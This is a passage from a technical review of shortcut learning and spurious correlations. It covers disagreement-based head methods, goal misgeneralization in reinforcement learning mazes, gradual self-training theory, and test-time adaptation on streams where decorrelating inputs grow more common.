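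### Why a few exceptions can go to waste

For ordinary training, 240 exceptions are not enough, partly because a network can memorise them. It then does well on the exceptions in its training data but poorly on new ones. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces much of a network's training accuracy on minority examples to a small set of neurons. Interfering with those neurons substantially lowers accuracy on the minority groups but barely affects accuracy on the majority.

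The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified model with a spurious feature of strength $\beta^s$ and an intended feature of strength $\beta^c$. Early in training, the model learns the spurious feature faster when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

Here α is the share of training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With 5% exceptions, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the network learns the spurious feature first if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature. If it is twice as strong, a quarter of the training examples would have to be exceptions to change the order. Adding 1% or 2% would hardly affect the order. But the condition only covers the start of training, and a network may still learn the intended feature later.

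A shortcut can also raise the total amount of data a network needs. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies labels that depend on whether two input coordinates have the same sign, so that neither coordinate is informative alone. Without a shortcut, a small network can learn this rule from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of input coordinates. With a simple linear shortcut, that many examples is no longer enough. Earlier estimates of how much data a feature requires may therefore be too low for concept disambiguation.

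### Labelled exceptions in games

In reinforcement learning, rewards do the job of labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied how many of its CoinRun training levels had the coin in a random place. With the coin randomly placed in 2% of levels, the agent ignored it far less often, and randomizing more levels reduced this further. Training used 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels with informative rewards. Somewhat fewer decorrelated the coin from the right-hand end, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the way there.

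ACE's CoinRun agent used only 50 unlabelled levels with moved coins. The original training experiment did not test any share of moved-coin levels between 0 and 2%, so it does not show what effect 50 rewarded levels, or 0.05%, would have.

A maze experiment in the same paper suggests that the kind of exception matters too. During training, a mouse agent had to find cheese that was always somewhere in the upper right part of the maze. As the area where the cheese could be grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on the location until the area was quite large. Cheese a few steps from the corner is technically an exception, but an agent that goes to the corner still nearly reaches it.

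Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested much lower shares. They built three maze games in which between 0.001% and 10% of training levels distinguished the true goal from the shortcut goal. Ordinary training needed about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third, where the shortcut was a dish that usually had the cheese on it. The 2% result for CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

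If scores range from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of the levels distinguishes the goals, an agent that ignores the true goal loses at most α on average. Small shares can therefore fail, because training that stops within ε of the best possible score can end with such an agent whenever α ≤ ε. In the dish game, training for much longer made only a slight difference, even though the procedure kept generating new levels and so produced more exceptions in total. For ordinary training, the fraction of exceptions seems to matter as well as their number.

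Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so these levels come up more often. In the game with the corner shortcut, every regret-based method they tried worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

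That version had an unusual advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level. When the method had to estimate this score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. All the methods also assume reliable rewards on the rare levels, so they use scarce labels efficiently but don't remove the need for them.

### When labelling is cheaper

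If the heads have already separated the concepts, labelling a few inputs where they disagree is almost certainly more useful than collecting more unlabelled images, which cannot show which concept the labellers meant. But if the pool contains no decorrelating inputs, there is nothing useful to label, and the user has to collect more data first.

In an intermediate case, a user might label disputed inputs to find exceptions for further training. The next table shows how many labels it would take to find 240 exceptions, as many as Waterbirds has, with the same imperfect heads as before.

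| Mix rate | Unlabelled inputs needed | Labels on disputed inputs | Labels on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,700 | 290 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 26,700 | 770 | 24,000 |
| 0.001 | 267,000 | 5,600 | 240,000 |

This is a favourable case, because heads that catch 90% of decorrelating inputs hardly need further training. At r = 0.01, even heads that catch only 20% would find one exception for every 11 labels, compared with one in 100 at random. But they would need a pool of 120,000 inputs, instead of the 26,700 needed at 90%. This could suit the hospital with images on file, though a user who has to pay for each new image might do better to label everything in a smaller pool.

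Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models can guide this kind of search. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that when an ordinary model and a regularised version of it disagree on an input, that input is more likely to come from the worst group than one drawn from the data as a whole. It also proves that, in its setting, disagreement is higher on minority examples whether or not the models depend on the spurious feature. By contrast, choosing inputs that a model gets wrong tends to pick the hardest or noisiest ones.

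### When no head has learned the intended concept

Labels help very little in choosing between heads that have all learned the shortcut. That is why, on Waterbirds-CC, choosing between two independently trained models gave a worst-group accuracy only about a point higher than using both together. DivDis had the same problem in its four-picture collages. For the hardest picture, a CIFAR photograph, the best of two heads scored 51.5% and the best of four scored 53.4%. Guessing gives 50%, so neither set contained a good classifier for that picture that could have been chosen using labels.

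A user may not notice this from the labels. With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right on each disputed input, so one of them always gets at least half the labels right. If both were guessing, there would still be an 8% chance that one of them got 12 or more of 16 labels right.

The "or" and "and" rules described earlier are harder to catch. The "and" head classifies landbirds on water correctly but gets waterbirds on land wrong. Landbirds on water are about four times as common in the Waterbirds target data, so this head would get about 13 of 16 disputed images right and look like a good bird classifier, even though its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. Checking the two kinds of disagreement separately would reveal the problem if the labelled sample contains some waterbirds on land. The user should then add the labelled images to the training data and train new heads,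 since neither existing head is worth keeping.

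## Gradual shift, where decorrelating inputs start out rare

A pool with too few decorrelating inputs today may have plenty in six months, so one option is to wait. Whether waiting helps depends on the kind of gradual shift. In some cases every input changes a little, as when a camera lens slowly yellows. In others, most inputs stay the same while a growing share are decorrelating, as when landbirds start to visit a lake and appear in one photograph in a thousand, then one in a hundred, then one in ten. The mix rate then rises slowly, but the earliest photographs of landbirds on the lake differ from the source images as much as later ones do.

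Most theory about gradual shift assumes that every input changes a little, but the main question for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE is how they handle a growing share of decorrelating inputs. No published test of any of these methods seems to use a stream with a rising mix rate. Daniels and colleagues kept the mix rate fixed within each run. Their result at r = 0.1 suggests how a model retrained from scratch would perform once the share has reached 10%, but not how a model that keeps training as the share rises would perform.

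### A stream of 100,000 inputs

Suppose the mix rate r rises linearly from 0 to 0.1 over 100,000 inputs. After n inputs, r is n/1,000,000 and the stream has contained about n²/2,000,000 decorrelating inputs. The first 10,000 inputs contain about 50 of them, the last 10,000 about 950 and the whole stream about 5,000. It takes about 2,450 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The table compares retraining on a window of the most recent 10,000 inputs with retraining on all inputs so far. It also gives the share of false pseudo-labels that ACE would assign with a fixed lower bound of 0.1, assuming that it ranks all the inputs together and does so perfectly.

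| Inputs so far | Last 10,000: decorrelating | Last 10,000: false pseudo-labels | Everything so far: decorrelating | Everything so far: false pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 (0.5%) | 95% | 50 (0.5%) | 95% |
| 25,000 | 200 (2%) | 80% | 310 (1.25%) | 88% |
| 50,000 | 450 (4.5%) | 55% | 1,250 (2.5%) | 75% |
| 100,000 | 950 (9.5%) | 5% | 5,000 (5%) | 50% |

The window and the full pool both violate the bound throughout the stream, though the window comes close to satisfying it at the end. If r kept rising at the same speed, the window would satisfy the bound after 105,000 inputs and the full pool only after 200,000. If r levelled off at 0.1, the window would satisfy the bound 10,000 inputs after that point, but the full pool never would.

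The recent window looks better for DivDis and D-BAT because its mix rate is higher. The full pool looks better for ACE if the user lowers the bound to 0.05, since ACE could then learn from 5,000 decorrelating inputs instead of 950. This assumes the older inputs are still typical, which they may not be if the camera has also changed.

If ACE's bound is raised along with the stream so that it always equals the current mix rate, half of the pseudo-labels are false at every point, because the full pool always has half the rate that the bound assumes. Halving the bound fixes this, but knowing to halve it requires knowing that r is rising linearly.

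Waiting also lets errors accumulate, because a background classifier mislabels every decorrelating input. A user who waits for 50,000 inputs before retraining gets about 1,250 errors.

### Self-training in small steps

The standard method for gradual shift is *gradual self-training*. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, start with a classifier trained on labelled source data. They also have a sequence of unlabelled datasets, each slightly further from the source than the last. The classifier labels the first of these datasets, and a new classifier trains on those labels. The new classifier labels the second dataset, and so on. If each step is small, most labels should be right, and each new classifier can adjust to the changed data.

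They tested this on handwritten digits rotated progressively from 0 to 60 degrees, and on portraits of American high-school students from 1905 to 1973, where the task was to classify gender. The table gives accuracy on the most rotated digits and the latest portraits.

| Method | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
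| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling the same intermediate digits gave only 38.0% accuracy, so the order of the data matters. The new classifiers also need regularisation, which limits how closely they can fit their training labels. Without it, a new classifier can reproduce the old one. In a separate comparison, removing regularisation reduced accuracy on the digits to 45.8%.

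Kumar and colleagues also tested a growing share of images with the final rotation. They kept the same source and final digits, but replaced the intermediate rotations with mixtures. In the first of 20 steps, 5% of the images had the final rotation of 55 to 60 degrees and the others were barely rotated. The share rose by 5 percentage points at each step. Gradual self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, no better than the 33.0% from training on the final data alone. This is the closest experiment to a rising mix rate, and the result is discouraging for self-training. However, it didn't involve a shortcut or several heads, so it isn't direct evidence about ACE.

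### Why the error bound does not cover a growing share

The theory measures each step by its *Wasserstein-infinity distance*, ρ. If one matches the inputs before and after the step as closely as possible, ρ is the furthest that any single input has to move. Kumar and colleagues prove that after T steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

$$\beta^{T+1}\left(\alpha_0 + \frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\ln(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{2}{1-\rho R}$$

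Here α₀ is the loss on the source data, n is the number of unlabelled inputs per step, B limits the size of the inputs, and 1/R is the margin, the target distance between the classifier's boundary and the data. The loss is between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that some linear classifier does well at every step, that the label frequencies stay the same, and that ρ is smaller than the margin.

The factor β is at least 2, so the bound grows quickly. With a source loss of 0.01 and unlimited data, the bound is at least 0.64 after five steps and exceeds 1 after six, which makes it uninformative. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the loss itself grows exponentially, so a better proof could not remove this growth without further assumptions.

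The condition on ρ fails when r, the share of decorrelating inputs, grows. When r rises from 0.010 to 0.011, a few landbirds have to move from forest to lake. If r rises by only 0.0001, fewer landbirds have to move, but they move just as far, so dividing the stream into smaller steps does not reduce ρ. The theorem would still apply if the margin were larger than the move from forest to lake, but then changing the background could not flip the classifier's answer, and the user would already have a classifier that does not rely on the shortcut.

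Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential bound with one that grows linearly:

$$\varepsilon_0 + O\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where ε₀ is the source error and Δ is the average distance between steps. Their distance can average over all inputs, so a few large moves count for little. If D is the distance from a landbird in a forest to one on a lake, the steps of the example stream add up to TΔ = 0.1D, however many steps there are. The term T/√n favours a few large steps. It is 0.1 for ten steps of 10,000 inputs and 3.2 for 100 steps of 1,000.

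This bound covers a growing share, but it limits only the average error. A classifier that uses only the background has an average error of 10% at r = 0.1, so it could satisfy a bound of about 10% while still relying on the shortcut.

Newer methods, such as those in *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) and *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), still build on self-training. Some work constructs artificial intermediate data, which might in principle turn a growing share of decorrelating inputs into many small changes. But it is hard to choose which images to connect. The source image that looks most like a landbird on a lake may well be a waterbird on a lake, and a path between the two would give the landbird the wrong label.

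### When self-training drops a shortcut

Self-training can remove a shortcut under some conditions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, analyse a linear classifier whose score adds a contribution from the intended feature to one from the spurious feature. They train it on unlabelled target data by minimising the average of $e^{-|s|}$, where $s$ is the score. This rewards confident predictions of either label, and they show it is equivalent to a form of self-training that updates its labels after every training step.

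Suppose the bird contributes 2 to the score in favour of the right label, and the background adds 1 when it matches the bird and subtracts 1 otherwise. If half of the target images match, the average loss is (e⁻³ + e⁻¹)/2 = 0.21. Ignoring the background gives e⁻² = 0.14, so training reduces the background's weight. But if the bird contributes nothing, using the background lowers the loss from 1 to 0.37, so training increases the background's weight.

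Chen and colleagues prove that self-training removes the spurious feature if the intended feature separates the classes well and the source classifier is already fairly accurate on the target data without relying too heavily on the spurious feature. They also describe a failure relevant to rare inputs. If the classifier is right and extremely confident about most images, those images have almost no effect on training, so a small group of uncertain images can increase the weight on the spurious feature.

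The proof also assumes that the spurious feature is unrelated to the label in the target data, which for two balanced concepts means r = 0.5. In the example above, the average loss at other mix rates is

$$(1-r)\,e^{-3} + r\,e^{-1}$$

At r = 0.1 this is 0.08, lower than the 0.14 from ignoring the background. Below about r = 0.27, training favors keeping this amount of background over dropping it entirely, even though the classifier has learned the bird well. The exact figure depends on the strengths assumed here, but the direction is clear, because when decorrelating inputs are rare, the shortcut usually makes predictions more confident, and self-training rewards confidence.

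The experiments all used target data in which the correlation had disappeared:

| Dataset | Shortcut in the source data | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, classifying gender | Hair colour, complete correlation | 81% | 88% |
| Digits, two classes | Colour, partial correlation | 94% | 96% |
| Digits, ten classes | Colour, 95% correlated | 82% | 91% |
| Digits, ten classes | Colour, 97% correlated | 72% | 67% |

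The source correlations in the last two rows differ by only two points, but self-training helped in the first and hurt in the second. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm to a weaker starting classifier. The CelebA result is encouraging because the source correlation was complete, but the classifier had clearly learned a good deal about gender before it used any target data. A source classifier that depends almost entirely on the shortcut will probably do as badly as the one in the last row, or worse.

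*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a related case, in which a strong model trains on labels from a weaker one. With enough of these labels, the strong model always improves on the weak one if the minority group has the same share in the labelled and unlabelled data. The gain shrinks with the square of the difference between the shares. If the source has no exceptions, that squared difference is 100 times larger at r = 0.1 than at r = 0.01. More decorrelating inputs can therefore make plain self-training worse, presumably because the weak model labels them wrongly. A method that trains heads to disagree can at least give those inputs a second label.

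### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation updates a model on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives, which makes it a natural candidate for streams. Tent, an early method, trains the model to be more confident in its predictions. EATA and SAR do the same, but only on inputs where the model is already fairly confident. Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared these with the more recent DeYO and their own method, DualTTA:

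| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Coloured digits, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8% | 62.9% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.6% | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| SAR | 82.9% | 53.6% | 11.8% |
| EATA | 80.7% | 52.2% | 17.6% |
| DeYO | 87.2% | 72.0% | 65.6% |
| DualTTA | 88.4% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

Tent and SAR raised average accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered worst-group accuracy by 8 to 9 points, so a user who monitored only the average would think the methods were helping.

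*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced DeYO, gives a likely reason. In the worst-performing Waterbirds group, the quarter of images with the most confident predictions had the lowest accuracy. Heat maps showed that the model relied more on the background in the confident mistakes and on the bird in the correct predictions. Selecting confident images therefore selects some of the least accurate labels.

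DeYO cuts each image into patches and shuffles them, which destroys the shape of the bird but keeps most of the colours and textures. It then adapts only on images that the model classifies confidently and whose predicted label becomes much less likely after the shuffle. DualTTA also alters the image's style and makes the model less confident where its prediction depends more on style than on shape.

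These large gains come from someone's knowledge that the object's shape matters. This knowledge decides between bird and background in advance, whereas DivDis and ACE try to learn both. It would not always help. In an X-ray, a chest drain also has a shape, so shuffling the image would not obviously favour the collapsed lung over the drain. Neither of these Waterbirds tests used a rising mix rate.

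Other recent work on streams mostly studies different kinds of change. *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) gradually varies a mixture of image corruptions over 1,000 batches of 100 inputs, the same total as the example stream. Its supervised methods receive up to 15 labels per batch. Labelling 15% of the example stream at random would produce about 750 labelled decorrelating inputs, more than three times as many as in the original Waterbirds training set, which would make the problem much easier. Success on corruptions also may not carry over to shortcuts. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which compares methods on an image model trained with captions, found that those that did best under corruptions were less competitive on natural shifts.

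Long stretches of one-sided data are another risk. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies streams in which a few classes dominate for long periods, which lets prediction biases build up. The example stream also starts out one-sided, since 99.5% of its first 10,000 inputs are ordinary. Kumar and colleagues show that self-training can double a classifier's loss even when the data do not change. Periodically retraining from the source model therefore seems safer than continuously updating one model.

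### Filtering for unusual inputs

A user could also try to raise the mix rate by keeping only some of the inputs. If a filter keeps decorrelating inputs k times as often as ordinary ones, the mix rate r′ of the filtered set is given by

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = k\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

For example, a novelty filter might keep half of the decorrelating inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones, so k = 10. The imperfect heads from earlier disagreed on 90% of decorrelating inputs and 2% of the others, so k = 45 if the user keeps every input on which they disagree.

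| Part of the stream | Original mix rate | After the novelty filter | After keeping disputed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 18% |
| Last 10,000 | 9.5% | 51% | 83% |
| All 100,000 | 5% | 34% | 70% |

If filters this good existed, they would help the older methods most. The novelty filter would bring the last 10,000 inputs to almost exactly the mix rate that suits DivDis, and keeping disputed inputs would bring them closer to what D-BAT needs. A user of ACE would have to set the lower bound for the filtered set rather than for the whole stream.

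However, an input can be novel without being decorrelating. Daniels and colleagues suggest setting ACE's bound by detecting unfamiliar inputs, but warn that the detector would have to avoid flagging inputs from a new domain on which the concepts still agree. If a tenth of the first 10,000 photographs come from a new camera and the filter keeps all of those, the mix rate of the filtered set falls from 4.8% to below 2%. About two thirds of the set then comes from the new camera, so the filter has mostly enriched a feature unrelated to birds.

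Decorrelating inputs can also look ordinary. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) distinguishes between batches that contain a few inputs from a very different distribution and batches in which a background feature is spuriously correlated with the class. A novelty filter suits the first kind, but in the second it may miss a landbird on a lake, because a network that mainly represents the background may group the bird with waterbirds on lakes and do so with high confidence.

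A filter that keeps uncertain inputs could therefore make decorrelating inputs even rarer. If it kept 1% of the decorrelating inputs and 5% of the ordinary ones, the mix rate would fall from 5% in the whole stream to about 1% in the kept inputs. Discarding uncertain inputs is also risky. At each step, Kumar and colleagues dropped the 10% of images on which the model was least confident. This is harmless for rotated digits, but it could remove every decorrelating input from the example stream if the model were unsure about them.

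### Keeping disputed inputs

Disagreement between heads is a more relevant signal than novelty because it concerns the labels. ACE already selects disputed inputs within each batch, and a user could also save them for later training. But k = 45 assumes that the heads have nearly separated the concepts. At the start of the stream, both heads may have learned the background, in which case they disagree only by mistake and k is close to 1.

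Even with the good heads, 82% of the disputed inputs from the first 10,000 are mistakes. If those are mostly blurry photographs, training on them teaches the heads to disagree about blur. The next selection contains more blurry photographs, and the set looks more and more consistent while the mix rate falls.

Some tests that detect distribution shift train a second classifier to disagree with the first on new data, much as D-BAT does. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that the loss in one of these tests is *inconsistent*, meaning that a classifier can minimise it without producing the greatest possible disagreement. The inputs on which the two classifiers disagree may therefore not be the most informative. The paper describes D-BAT's objective as related, but this result does not necessarily apply to D-BAT.

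### Storing inputs over time

Storing inputs increases the number of decorrelating examples, but it raises the mix rate only if the user also selects them well. Suppose the user has room for 1,000 images at the end of the example stream. A random sample of the whole stream would contain about 50 decorrelating images, and the latest 1,000 images would contain about 100. A random sample of the disputed images would contain about 700 if the heads had been good throughout.

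When decorrelating inputs become more common over time, the oldest inputs are the least useful. The first 10,000 contribute 45 real disagreements and about 200 mistakes, while the last 10,000 contribute about 855 real disagreements and 180 mistakes. A user should therefore rescore the stored images whenever the heads improve, and drop those on which the heads no longer disagree. Rescoring does not correct mistakes that the new heads share with the old ones.

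Labelling stored images would help, but a few correct labels can have little effect among thousands of pseudo-labels. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes this problem for minority groups on which the original model does badly, where wrong pseudo-labels outweigh the trusted labels in training. The paper builds on methods that use the labelled data to estimate and correct the bias in the pseudo-labels. Here, those methods would need at least some labelled decorrelating inputs.

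Storage is more valuable when r stays low instead of rising. At a constant r of 0.001, a window of 10,000 inputs has about 10 decorrelating ones, and 100,000 stored inputs have about 100. Those 100 may be enough to learn from, but the user would still need a better way to find them, since only about 4% of the inputs on which the good heads disagree would be decorrelating.
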